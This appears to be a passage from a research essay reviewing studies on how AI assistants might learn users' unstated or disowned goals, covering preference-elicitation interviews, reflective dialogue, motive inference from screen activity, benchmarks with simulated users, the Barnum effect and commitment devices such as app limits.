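The experiment can't show which kind of evidence is closer to what people would endorse, because it scores each agent by whether it agrees with choices the same person made later in the session. Any mismatch between instructions and choices therefore counts against the instructions. A subject might write "go for the higher average" because she thinks that rule is sensible, then take the safe option because she is nervous. The experiment would record a bad instruction, but her choice could equally be a lapse. The novelist's screen-time log would likewise score much higher than her statement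 that she wants to write. Ellis and Huang say that present bias, or the wish to look good, can obscure a person's true preferences, and they leave such settings to future research.

Ellis and Huang could have scored their agents against choices that people had reconsidered. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 students to make hypothetical choices involving risk, then showed them which of their choices were inconsistent and let them reconsider. The new choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms tested. The written instructions might have done better if the agents had been scored against choices like these. But the students may have changed some answers only because a researcher had pointed out a conflict, and people can still regret choices that are consistent.

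### Interviews about a social media feed

People also write poor instructions because they don't foresee the cases an AI will have to handle. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tried to fix this with an AI interviewer. They asked 400 people to describe, in their own words, a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. Half of them then answered the interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, they rated how much that preference mattered. The other half wrote a second description using a short list of the same considerations. The researchers built a feed from each description and showed every participant their two feeds side by side, in random order.

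| How participants made their second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI interview** | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| **Written list of considerations** | 33% | 37% | 28% |

One participant had asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours without naming a sport. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the answer led to a feed without the soccer that had filled the first one. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their first feeds. The written list reminded participants to think about tone and purpose but brought no reliable improvement, so the gain seems to come from being asked specific questions with examples.

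More detail did not always help. A participant who wanted posts about Star Wars got fewer of them after the interview, probably because the extra preferences diluted the one that mattered most. Participants may also have guessed which feed they had worked harder on and rated it higher. The study lasted only one session, so we don't know whether participants would still have liked the feed a month later.

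The interview also seems to have changed the people who took part. Interviewed participants rated even their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs, and Popowski and colleagues suspect that the interview made them more exacting. Participants also often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, so some of the preferences in the final description may not have existed before the interview.

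### What people can't or won't put into words

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, followed people for longer: fifteen users, nearly all academics, tried their system for a median of 11 days. The system, Bonsai, also builds Bluesky feeds from users' plain descriptions of what they want. A language model proposes accounts and searches to draw on, along with rules about what to include or limit. The user edits these and chooses how to balance relevance, recency and popularity. The model then scores each post against the user's rules.

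The study had no control group, so it can't show that Bonsai's feeds were better than the alternatives. Annotators judged that 70% of sampled posts were relevant to what users had written. This measures whether the feeds followed users' descriptions, but the descriptions might have been wrong. The interviews with users are more informative. Four people put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five made few changes and were content. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either stopped using it or built a different one. One user wanted more control without much effort.

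Some wishes were hard to state. One person tried to get a feed that matched their sense of humour but struggled to explain it. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict because it was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when the people living through the conflict could not ignore it. An app that watched this person scroll past the news could have inferred the preference without making them state it.

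But Bonsai's users also gave a reason to trust clicks less. One was relieved that likes and replies no longer affected what the feed showed next. On other platforms, this person had chosen reactions carefully to avoid spoiling the feed. People who know that an algorithm tracks their behavior can adjust it, much as they adjust what they say.

### A dialogue about respect

Feeds are a matter of taste, and a user can quickly tell whether she likes one. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried a similar approach with moral judgments. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simple simulated world in which a blue figure gathered apples among three other figures, each with its own orchard. The participants had to teach a program what it would mean for the blue figure to behave respectfully.

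The program showed each participant a few varied examples and asked whether the behaviour was respectful and why. It then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others they might consider. A participant might have objected to the blue figure entering someone else's orchard, for instance, and then have to decide whether it matters that the figure picked up litter there. If this changed their mind, they could go back and revise their answers. Next, the program asked about the example it was least sure of, using the measure

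uncertainty = 1 − |*p* − *q*|

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities it gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, so the program would ask about it before one with 0.95 and 0.05, which scores 0.1. A language model then used the whole conversation to judge new examples.

The comparison program saw examples and explanations but held no reflective dialogue. It agreed with participants' own labels 59% of the time, compared with 68% for the program with the dialogue and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The dialogue raised agreement from 53% to 65% in that study.

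Conventional machine learning did worse than the dialogue on respect but better on cars. For respect, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached only 59%, although the dialogue needed just four examples. For cars, a similar network reached 79%. Blair and colleagues suggest that dialogue helps most when people disagree and examples are scarce. That fits the study of respect, in which only one pair of participants relied on exactly the same features. But agreement between people can't fully explain the result for cars, because the car network learned from one person at a time.

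These figures come from an old language model, GPT-3.5, and a current one would probably judge new examples better. The design also has a problem that a newer model would not fix. Participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, and several said that the program's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. The program may therefore have predicted their labels better partly because it had influenced them. Blair and colleagues acknowledge this influence, but they see reflection as a way of forming preferences in unfamiliar situations and regard the change as part of the benefit.

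### Moving people towards their most considered choice

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose making this kind of help the main purpose of algorithms that advise people. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls, and use it for the choice a person would make if she had carefully processed all the information available at the time. She doesn't have to do all of the thinking herself, since an algorithm could do some of it for her. Philosophers have long objected to idealised reflection of this kind, but Ludwig and colleagues are mainly interested in what existing methods assume about people's mistakes. They write the mistake as

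*ε*(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D*\*(*X*)

where *X* covers the person and her circumstances, *D*(*X*) is what she chooses, and *D*\*(*X*) is what she would choose on careful reflection.

Suppose two workers, Ana and Ben, each save 3% of their pay. On reflection, Ana would save 8%, and Ben, who is about to be evicted, would save nothing. Ana therefore saves 5 percentage points too little, and Ben saves 3 too much.

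| Approach | What it assumes about the error | What happens to Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Revealed preference** | It is zero, or close to it | Both stay at 3% |
| **Nudging** | It has the same sign for everyone, or at least on average | A default of 6% cuts Ana's error to −2 but raises Ben's to +6 |
| **Recommender system** | It averages zero among similar people in similar situations | Both get the plan that similar workers chose |

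None of these approaches allows for mistakes that are large and differ in direction from person to person. Ludwig and colleagues think algorithms could do so by explaining the options, supplying predictions and warning people about common errors in reasoning. Better explanations alone can help. In New York City, 47% of people who received a court summons for a low-level offence failed to appear, and a clearer form cut this by seven percentage points.

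Their main example is Save More Tomorrow, a retirement savings programme that Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004. Its first version offered 315 employees a conversation with a financial consultant, and 286 accepted. Of those, 28% agreed to save more immediately, 56% decided to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose not to increase their savings, whereas a single default would have treated all of them alike.

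The programme suggests that people want this help and use it differently, but it does not show that each of them reached their most considered choice. The consultant's software usually recommended the maximum the plan allowed, but he had noticed that the average worker who heard such a figure did nothing. So he first asked people how much they were willing to save, and limited the recommended increase to five percentage points unless they offered to save more. This was probably sensible, but it means his judgment affected what they chose. The design also favours a person's earlier wishes over her later ones. Workers commit savings from a future pay rise well before they receive it, just as the novelist installs the phone lock in advance, on Sunday.

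### Is a stable choice a considered one?

Checking whether an algorithm has helped requires a way to recognise *D*\*. Ludwig and colleagues suggest a test that they admit is imperfect. A developer would give a small random sample of users more information and present the decision to them in other ways. People who have already reached their considered choice should be less likely to change it.

Some people stick to a choice for worse reasons. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are often confident in their misconceptions, so confidence is a poor sign that a choice is sound. Stability is probably a poor sign too. If Ben is convinced that his landlord would never evict him, he may go on saving no matter how many reminders he gets.

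A change of mind isn't good evidence of a mistake either. In experments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues found that low confidence often meant that people were unsure whether a gamble would pay off or barely cared which option they got, not that they suspected an error. Someone who is almost indifferent between saving 5% and 6% may change her answer when the question changes without either answer being wrong.

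Persuasion is harder to rule out, because its effects can last. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. That result was welcome, but an assistant might also talk the novelist into giving up her book. If she still agreed a week later, the test could not distinguish her agreement from a decision she had reached herself.

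An assistant could try to stay neutral while helping people reflect. Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that was told not to steer people, only to help them examine what they knew and how an opponent might reason. They assigned 1,173 people to seven minutes with the chatbot, seven minutes of written reflection, or an unrelated video, then put them into groups of three to discuss a policy. The chatbot groups had better discussions than either of the others, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Their opinions also changed at a different stage, during the reflection instead of the discussion, so a neutral questioner can still influence people. The experiment measured how well people argued afterwards, so it can't show whether their opinions had moved closer to their own considered views.

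Leaving people to reflect alone is not obviously safer. Li and colleagues describe a theory that people reason mainly to defend their positions to others, so that someone thinking alone tends to collect arguments for what she already believes. People may also overrate their own reflection. Tarvirdians (2025), in *Reflection Before Action*, scored the depth and breadth of what people considered before a personal decision, and found that they overestimated both.

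A better test would vary the kind of pressure. Someone who has thought carefully about her savings should ignore a new slogan but reconsider if she learns that her employer will match her contributions, whereas a stubborn person would ignore both. To detect persuasion, developers could randomly assign users to advisers that lean in opposite directions. If both groups end up making similar choices, the advisers probably didn't create those choices. This would test the tool across many people, but it couldn't show whether a particular user had been swayed, because talking to one adviser would affect how she responded to the other.

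In *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"* (Nagaraj, 2025), the economist Abhishek Nagaraj objects that the test covers only a short period. A person's choice may survive every challenge this month and still look like a mistake to them at seventy. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such cases by definition, since they ask only for the best choice given what the person could have known. That is a fair standard for judging an adviser, but a less satisfactory account of what is good for the person.

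Nagaraj also ran a small simulation in which he biased an AI agent towards a luxury car, against its considered preference. A general message about practicality didn't overcome the bias, but a reminder to reflect on its own values did. He could tell when the agent had reached its considered preference because he had chosen that preference in advance, but nobody knows what the novelist's considered preference is.

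### Which route suits which goal?

The three routes have different weaknesses for each kind of unavowed goal:

| Kind of goal | Asking | Watching | Helping to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unarticulated** | Works well if the questions are specific | Often works, from a few informative choices | Useful, but may add preferences that hardly matter |
| **Unnoticed** | Mostly fails | Can find a pattern, but not its purpose | Might reveal the goal or create one |
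| **Concealed** | Produces the public version | Works only while the person is off guard | Adds little, since the person already knows |
| **Disowned** | Works if the person is frank | Mistakes the urge for a wish | Can help the person plan against the urge |

When people have a goal but haven't put it into words, the easiest way to learn it is usually good enough. If Tim has several contacts named Jon, his phone could check the call log to see which one he calls late at night, or it could ask him. The feed interviews suggest that people need a concrete question, because a general request to be thorough made little difference.

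An assistant might best infer goals that people haven't noticed by combining the routes. Claude's descriptions of how people chose between lotteries predicted their behaviour slightly better than the people's own descriptions did, so a program can sometimes describe a pattern that the person left out. It could then show her the pattern and ask whether she recognises it. It would need to interpret her answer carefully, because participants in both the feed interviews and the study of respect readily adopted what a program suggested. If an assistant told the novelist that she was afraid of being judged, she might agree because it sounded perceptive. If she scrolled less on evenings when she had shown nobody her pages, it would be safer to tell her only that and let her explain it.

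Helping people reflect does little to reveal a goal they are hiding. If a user thinks her employer reads the logs, she would use an interview meant to help her reflect to make her public preferences more detailed and convincing. She would probably say more if she knew that nobody else could see her answers, and this privacy would help more than better questions.

Watching people does the most harm when they disown a goal they act on. Suppose a man looks through his former partner's photographs every night. An agent that had watched him for 13 evenings would predict the fourteenth almost perfectly. If it took this habit as his preference, it would have the photographs ready for him, even though he would probably tell it to hide them if it asked him in the afternoon.

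## Can language models infer motives that users have not stated?

A language model can read someone's drafts, messages and calendar together and suggest a reason for what they do. This goes beyond describing a pattern in the person's choices, because it also attributes a purpose to them. Models now readily suggest such reasons, and people often find them convincing, but it is much less clear how often they are right.

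### From screenshots to motives

Some systems only describe the user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents one called a general user model. A language model reads screenshots, emails or other records and writes short statements about the person, each with a confidence score. In one example, it writes that a user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with confidence 6 out of 10. When the user sends ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the program revises the statement to say that the recipes regularly distract the user, and raises its confidence to 10.

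Eighteen people gave the program their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They called 76% of them accurate, including every one in which the program had full confidence. Shaikh and colleagues point out that accuracy alone is easy to achieve, since a program could just write that the person is using a computer. They also checked the confidence scores with

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

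where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 if the participant called the statement accurate and 0 if not. Lower is better, and the program scored 0.17. But a program that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 0.18. The real scores did only slightly better than that, partly because the program was underconfident.

Knowing that a user looks at recipes does not explain why, which is the inversion problem again. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer motives from behaviour in three steps. First, a language model turns a chat log or a day of screenshots into factual observations. Next, a model looks for groups of observations that recur or seem to contradict each other, and for each group it writes an "insight", an inference about the user's motive. One observation can support several insights, or none. Finally, the model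 groups insights from different days in the same way and writes new ones, which should help separate lasting motives from passing ones. Each final insight lists the situations it applies to and its supporting evidence.

One example concerns Amy, a researcher writing a paper with ChatGPT's help. She asks for its honest opinion on whether her discussion section has enough nuance. ChatGPT responds with a new draft, which she calls "too pretentious", and she tells it to stick to refining. The program records that she asked for a more theoretical rewrite and then rejected it, and that she keeps adjusting ChatGPT's text to match her own tone. From these and other observations, it infers that she wants AI to speed up her writing but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice. After comparing insights across sessions, it concludes that Amy wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries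 about seeming inaccessible, at least when she presents academic work.

A human reader might well make the same guess. But Amy would also have rejected the draft if she had no such worry and the draft really was pretentious.

The method can find things a person might not have noticed because it groups observations across topics. An ordinary clustering program grouped Amy's messages about an air show, while the lattice connected her use of ChatGPT to check her results, her use of Gemini to turn notes into prose, and the concerns in her own paper about people relying too much on AI.

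This freedom also makes it easy to find a motive that isn't there. Zhao and colleagues note that someone who juggles administrative tasks may look overcommitted if the program also records them volunteering for extra work, but like a procrastinator if it also records unfinished high-priority tasks, and many people do both. The program's instructions add to the problem by telling the model to write at least three insights, defining an insight as a "remarkable realization", and suggesting that it look for tensions and contradictions. A model that follows these instructions can't report that a user had an uneventful week and that her stated goals were her real ones.

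### What participants thought of the results

Nine people let the program record their screens for at least four days. They then rated how far they agreed that a statement was accurate, and that it revealed "something important about who I am". Half of the statements were the program's insights and half came from a general user model, with 174 ratings in all. In a second study, 12 other people rated 140 actions that AI agents proposed for 35 of their tasks. Half of the actions came from Dawn, an agent that used the insights, and half from an agent that used only facts about the task.

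| What people rated | With inferred motives | Without | *p* (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Depth of the statement** (−3 to 3) | 1.17 | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
| **Accuracy of the statement** (−3 to 3) | 1.30 | 1.72 | 0.08 |
| **Action addresses an underlying need** (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 3.84 | 0.01 |
| **Action helps with the immediate task** (1 to 7) | 4.87 | 4.87 | 1.00 |
| **Action is novel** (1 to 7) | 3.59 | 3.16 | 0.07 |

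Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one.

Participants clearly found the insights deeper, but the insights are probably also a little less accurate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that they are deeper "without sacrificing accuracy" because the difference in accuracy ratings narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Participants still rated the insights as less accurate, and missing the threshold doesn't show that the two kinds of statement are equally accurate. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true gap between about zero and 0.9 points. The loss of accuracy was significant in a second test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their averages (*p* = 0.04), but not in a third, which allowed for differences between participants (*p* = 0.09). Zhao and colleagues had expected some loss, because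 interpreting behaviour is riskier than describing it. On average, participants still agreed that the insights were accurate.

In interviews, some participants said they had learned something. The program connected one man's habits of checking Instagram likes, coding rankings and his peers' salaries, and inferred that he judges himself by external measures. He knew about each habit but said he would not have connected them, so the program came fairly close to inferring a motive he had not noticed. Another participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the program's insights. But this person had "regularly talked" to their spouse about the same thing, so the program had only put what they already knew into better words.

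People disagreed with other insights. One insight was that a man's cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and reading it made him wonder whether he had a problem. He agreed that there was a tension but not that it was bad. A woman whom the program had observed only during spring break said that several insights did not match how she saw herself.

The ratings of actions are also hard to interpret. Dawn used the insight that a student switched between apps to cope with difficult work, and proposed splitting her report into small tasks with scheduled breaks. The other agent proposed an outline. The student thought Dawn's plan addressed her needs very well, but small tasks and breaks would suit most people writing a report, whatever their reason for switching apps.

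### Benchmarks with a known answer

Other researchers use simulated users to avoid depending on people's opinions of themselves. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden preference, such as avoiding spicy food, and had it play a user who wants restaurant tips for Mumbai. A second model, the assistant, could ask up to ten questions and had to make a recommendation after each answer. A third model judged whether the recommendation met all the user's hidden preferences. One assistant asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, while another went into detail about regional dishes and didn't ask about restrictions until its fifth.

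Success ranged from 32% to 98% across all the tasks, which also included a guessing game and summarising texts. With three hidden preferences, every assistant succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions, but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. The models were small and are now well out of date, so the pattern matters more than the exact success rates. The most common errors were discovering a preference and later ignoring it or applying it only in part. When the simulated user volunteered comments on drafts, GPT-4o-mini's success on three sets of texts to summarise rose from between 64% and 80% to at least 98%.

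Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested whether models could pick up preferences from earlier conversations without asking. They invented 100 users with 13 preferences each, and had each user reveal ten in four ways, from a direct statement to scattered remarks about experiences over several conversations. Models gave worse open-ended answers when the clues were less direct or surrounded by more unrelated conversation. The models also had trouble extending a preference to a new area, for example from cruelty-free cosmetics to eco-friendly cleaning products.

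Multiple-choice scores in the same study were suspiciously high. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong answers may contain it, so a model can find the right answer by picking the odd one out, without knowing anything about the user.

The newest scores come from PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark in which users never state the relevant preference outright. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses 5,000 of its multiple-choice questions, based on 200 invented people. In *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a new memory system that combines weak clues from different conversations. The model got 62.9% right with a history of 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and 51.9% with 128,000. GPT-5-Chat had scored 45.6% and 41.4% in the benchmark's original tests, but it dates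 from 2025, and the strongest current models may do much better.

Ke and colleagues give an example from a similar benchmark. A user says that a salad fits their "dietary needs" and the other options don't. All the other options contain dairy, so the program should infer that the user avoids dairy. A real person who made the same remark might only be trying to lose weight. The benchmark has one right answer because its designers chose the preference first and wrote the behaviour to fit it.

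Nobody has written down the novelist's motive in this way. Simulated users also know their own preferences, and in the study by Tsaknakis and colleagues they answer every question truthfully. These benchmarks therefore mostly test whether models can infer preferences that users know but haven't stated. They provide little evidence about goals that a user hasn't noticed, would hide or would reject. They can still rule out weak systems, because a model that can't work out that someone avoids dairy is unlikely to discover that she is afraid of being judged.

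Researchers can also use invented people to catch a model that makes things up, because they can check its guesses against a complete profile, which they don't have for a real user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how language models fabricate user profiles, gives each invented person 15 attributes, such as an occupation, a pet and exercise habits, but has them reveal only three facts. Some of these people defy the stereotypes of their job by design, so a model that guesses the rest from the job alone will get them wrong.

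### Why people accept wrong descriptions of themselves

The usual way to check an inference about a real user is to ask them whether it is right, but their answer can mislead. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave people generic personality statements, told them the statements had been written specially for them, and found that they rated the statements as highly accurate. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. Later research found that people accept favourable descriptions more readily and think whoever wrote them is more skilled.

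Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, found that people judge an AI's predictions about them to be more valid and more personal when the predictions are flattering. In the experiment, 238 people played ten rounds of an investment game with imaginary money, then read predictions about how they would invest in future. The predictions supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and a personality test, but Lee had fixed them in advance. A random half of the players read that they were rational investors who would do well, and the rest read that they were impulsive and would do badly. On a scale from 1 to 7, players rated the flattering predictions 4.89 for validity and 5.18 for how personal they seemed, compared with 3.70 on both measures for the unflattering ones.

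The predictions were assigned at random, so the flattering ones can't have fitted their readers better on average. Players rated the AI predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones and about as valid as those from the personality test. More reflective thinkers were not significantly less affected by flattery.

Similarly, *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of Chinese social media, found that many users who gave an opinion on the chatbot DeepSeek's fortune-telling called it highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The study attributes this to the Barnum effect and to people being more likely to post about an astonishing reading than a dull or wrong one.

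The Barnum effect could explain part of the enthusiasm for behaviour latticing. All nine people who rated the insights for accuracy were graduate students or research assistants in computer science. One insight was that a participant was always preparing in order to put off intellectually difficult work, and another was that a participant avoided decisions about her own career. Both would fit a good many doctoral students. The program also looks for tensions, and a statement that pairs two opposite tendencies is hard to reject, because most people can find themselves in at least one half of it. One participant in the test of general user models, apparently meaning it as praise, said: "People should use this instead of asking for zodiac signs or MBTIs." (MBTI is a popular personality test.)

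Flattery can't explain all of it, though. Many of the insights were unflattering, and participants accepted some of these. The link between likes, rankings and salaries was also much more specific than a horoscope.

People may also reject a description that is true. One participant said that a blunt statement from a general user model was "not wrong per se" but felt weird in writing, and someone less frank might have marked it as false. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an answer can tell an assistant. Suppose the assistant gives an inferred motive a 30% chance of being right. Suppose also that people accept a flattering motive 80% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false, and an unflattering one 40% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. The chance that the motive is right then becomes:

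| | The user accepts it | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering motive** | 36% | 18% |
| **Unflattering motive** | 63% | 22% |

If the user accepts a flattering motive, the assistant learns very little, because she would probably have accepted it even if it were wrong. It learns much more if she accepts an unflattering one. Rejecting an unflattering motive still lowers the chance that it is right, though only from 30% to 22%. An assistant that treated her denial as evidence for the motive could never discover that it was wrong.

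### What better evidence would look like

The easiest improvement would be to have the nine participants rate insights about themselves and one another without knowing whom each insight described. If they found the insights about others just as accurate as their own, the program's insights would apply to computer science students in general. Researchers could test Dawn similarly by giving it another student's insights and checking whether its proposals seemed any less helpful.

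A stronger test compares an inference with what the person does later. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained a program this way on more than 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people. The program writes down its reasoning about what the user is doing, looks up relevant past reasoning, and predicts the next actions. A language model then scores the prediction from 0 to 1 by its similarity to what the user did, and the program learns from the score. It scored at least 0.5 on 17.1% of its predictions, and on 26% of those in which it was highly confident. These rates are better than they may seem, because a person could do thousands of different things next.

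This score doesn't depend on the user's opinion of herself, so flattery can't raise it. But the novelist will open the video app at nine whether she is tired or afraid, so predicting that she will open it would not reveal which of these is her motive. A useful test needs a situation in which the two motives would lead her to act differently.

Suppose she agrees to six evenings on which the assistant deletes whatever she has written at midnight, before anyone can read it. If fear of judgment is what stops her, she might write on 60% of such evenings, but if she just needs rest, on only 20%. Say she writes on four of the six. The evidence then favours fear over rest by

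(0.6⁴ × 0.4²) / (0.2⁴ × 0.8²) ≈ 20 to 1

This would be far more informative than her saying the insight felt true. It would still be inconclusive, since she might have written more just because the exercise was new, and the 60% and 20% are assumptions about how fear and tiredness affect people.

The assistant would also have to record its prediction beforehand and keep it from her. If she knew it suspected fear, she might write to prove it wrong, or stop because the explanation gave her an excuse. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) describes a user who held off resigning because a chatbot's reading matched worries they already had. Someone looking only at what the user did next might have counted the reading as a success.

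Even if a user's behaviour showed that she had a motive, it wouldn't show whether she would accept that motive as her own. Whether she later regrets help based on that motive is better evidence. Researchers could randomly vary whether an agent's help each week was based on the user's own inferred motives or on someone else's, then ask her a month later which help she was glad of and which she wished she had refused. Regret can mislead too, but she would be judging how the help had affected her, whereas participants in the Dawn study were mostly rating proposals they had not yet tried.

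## Why can a machine often neither stop nor satisfy a hidden goal?

Suppose the six evenings of unread pages had shown that the novelist does scroll to avoid being judged, and suppose she rejected that aim once she saw it. Her assistant could try to stop her from pursuing it, for example by locking the video app. Or it could try to satisfy the aim in a way that still let her write the book.

A lock that works perfectly can still fail to help her. She might install it on Sunday and delete it on Tuesday, or keep it and spend the evening rearranging her bookshelves, which protects her from judgment just as well. She might also never install it because she is afraid it would work.

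### Barriers people set for themselves

In economics, a commitment device is a barrier that people set against their own later choices. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines whose staff approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them a savings account. Smokers could deposit money for six months but could not withdraw it. The bank then tested their urine for nicotine. It returned the money to smokers who passed and gave everyone else's to charity.

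Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, studied 1,000 employees of a large American company. They paid some employees $10 per visit to the company gym, for up to three visits a week over four weeks. They then invited about half of this group to stake their own money on a promise not to go more than 14 days without a visit during the next eight weeks.

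In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) followed 1,933 American adults and let a random group set daily time limits for each app on their phones. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, most of the group could extend it, either at once or after a delay of up to 20 minutes, but a fifth of the group could not.

| | Uptake | Result during the programme | Later result |
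|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoking deposits** | 11% | 34% of those who signed up passed the six-month test | Smokers offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than others to pass a surprise test at 12 months |
| **Gym contracts** | 12% | About 30% of those offered a contract used the gym in a given week, compared with 20% of the control group | Attendance was still higher a year later |
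| **Phone limits** | 89% | Use of six popular apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16% | Use was still 19 minutes lower in the twelfth week |

These experiments are a favourable test for barriers, because the participants knew which desire they were trying to resist, as a smoker does. Someone who hasn't noticed a goal doesn't know where to put the barrier.

### Taking the barrier down

The smokers couldn't withdraw their deposits, but they could stop adding to them. Those who eventually failed made seven deposits on average, while those who passed made 21. By the halfway point, only about one in ten of those who would fail was still making deposits, so most of them had little to lose by smoking.

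John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found a similar result with savings. Participants chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of participants defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they may have chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. People who underestimate a temptation will tend to choose a penalty that is too weak to stop them, so they give in and bear the penalty as well.

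Phone users also loosened the limits they set for themselves. Those limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but use fell by 22 minutes, mainly because people extended their time. A stricter limit isn't obviously better. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, point out that people may come to regret a limit they can't relax and stop using the tool altogether, while a limit they can relax instantly does little.

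A short delay might avoid both problems. Suppose another half-hour of videos is worth 6 to the novelist while she watches and costs her 8 in tiredness the next day. As before, she counts the present at full value and everything later at half. If she can extend her limit immediately, she compares

6 − (½ × 8) = +2

and carries on watching. If she has to wait 20 minutes, the videos are also in the future, so she halves both figures:

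(½ × 6) − (½ × 8) = −1

She puts the phone down. The delay works only if 20 minutes feels like "later" to her, and the best length is still an open question. It also works only if she is drawn to the videos. If she is instead avoiding her manuscript, the manuscript will be just as frightening 20 minutes later.

### Finding another outlet

Of the 22 minutes that the phone limits saved, 12 went to other apps on the same phone. People also estimated that they spent about four more minutes a day on the limited services on other devices, though that figure is less certain. An assistant that judged its success by logged use of the blocked apps would count all 22 minutes as a gain.

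The shift doesn't prove that people were pursuing the same goal elsewhere. Some may have used the time to message a friend, which could be what they had hoped to do more of. To find out, a researcher would need to know what people got from the first app.

Alexander's comparison with controlled burns suggests that an urge may return stronger if someone suppresses it too strictly, just as unburnt wood feeds a bigger fire. That would be a worse problem than diversion.

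Phone use did not follow this pattern. Allcott and colleagues paid another random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the six apps for 19 minutes a day less than other participants, and in the next three weeks for 12 minutes a day less. Use seems to have created a habit of further use, which cutting down weakened.

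The paid group also did not move their time to other apps. Allcott and colleagues do not explain why payments and limits had different effects. One possible reason is that someone who reaches a limit is still holding her phone, while someone paid to cut down has planned to do something else.

The best-known evidence for a rebound comes from research on thoughts. In "white bear" experiments, people try not to think about a white bear, and some studies found that they thought about it more afterwards. *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to* describes the psychologist Daniel Wegner's explanation, in which one mental process looks for other things to think about, while a second checks for the unwanted thought and so has to keep it available. When the person stops trying, the first process ends and the thought comes back.

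That finding is now in doubt. According to a 2025 review, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, suppression works while people are doing it, unless they are also doing a demanding task. Researchers have not replicated the later rebound well enough, and selective publication has probably exaggerated it. In a different kind of experiment, healthy people who practise stopping a memory whenever they see a reminder of it remember it less well afterwards.

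In a 2023 study, *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, people practised not imagining events they feared. The fears that were most intense at the start lost the most vividness. They had not rebounded three months later, but by then the fears that people had not practised suppressing had faded about as much. So the training seems to have been harmless, but its lasting benefit is unclear.

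Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024) add in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* that therapists distrust suppression partly because of its association with psychoanalytic ideas about repression and with disputed claims about recovered memories.

This research is about thoughts, so it can't show what happens when someone blocks a goal. The novelist may be using the videos to suppress the thought of being judged. But the evidence weakens the assumption that a blocked urge must come back stronger. The phone experiment suggests diversion is the more common problem.

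### Refusing the tool

Alexander's readers discussed why a procrastinator might avoid anti-procrastination techniques for fear that they would work. One said that at some level he wanted to waste time online, so he avoided arranging his life in a way that would make him work. A lock can't help someone who won't install it for this reason.

It is hard to know how common this is. Only 11% of the smokers accepted the deposit account, although 73% said they wanted to stop smoking at some point. But just 18% wanted to stop now, so many may have refused because the offer came too early. They may also have distrusted the bank or been unwilling to risk the money. Convenience also mattered, since about 12% signed up when a collector would visit them each week, compared with 4% when they had to go to a branch.

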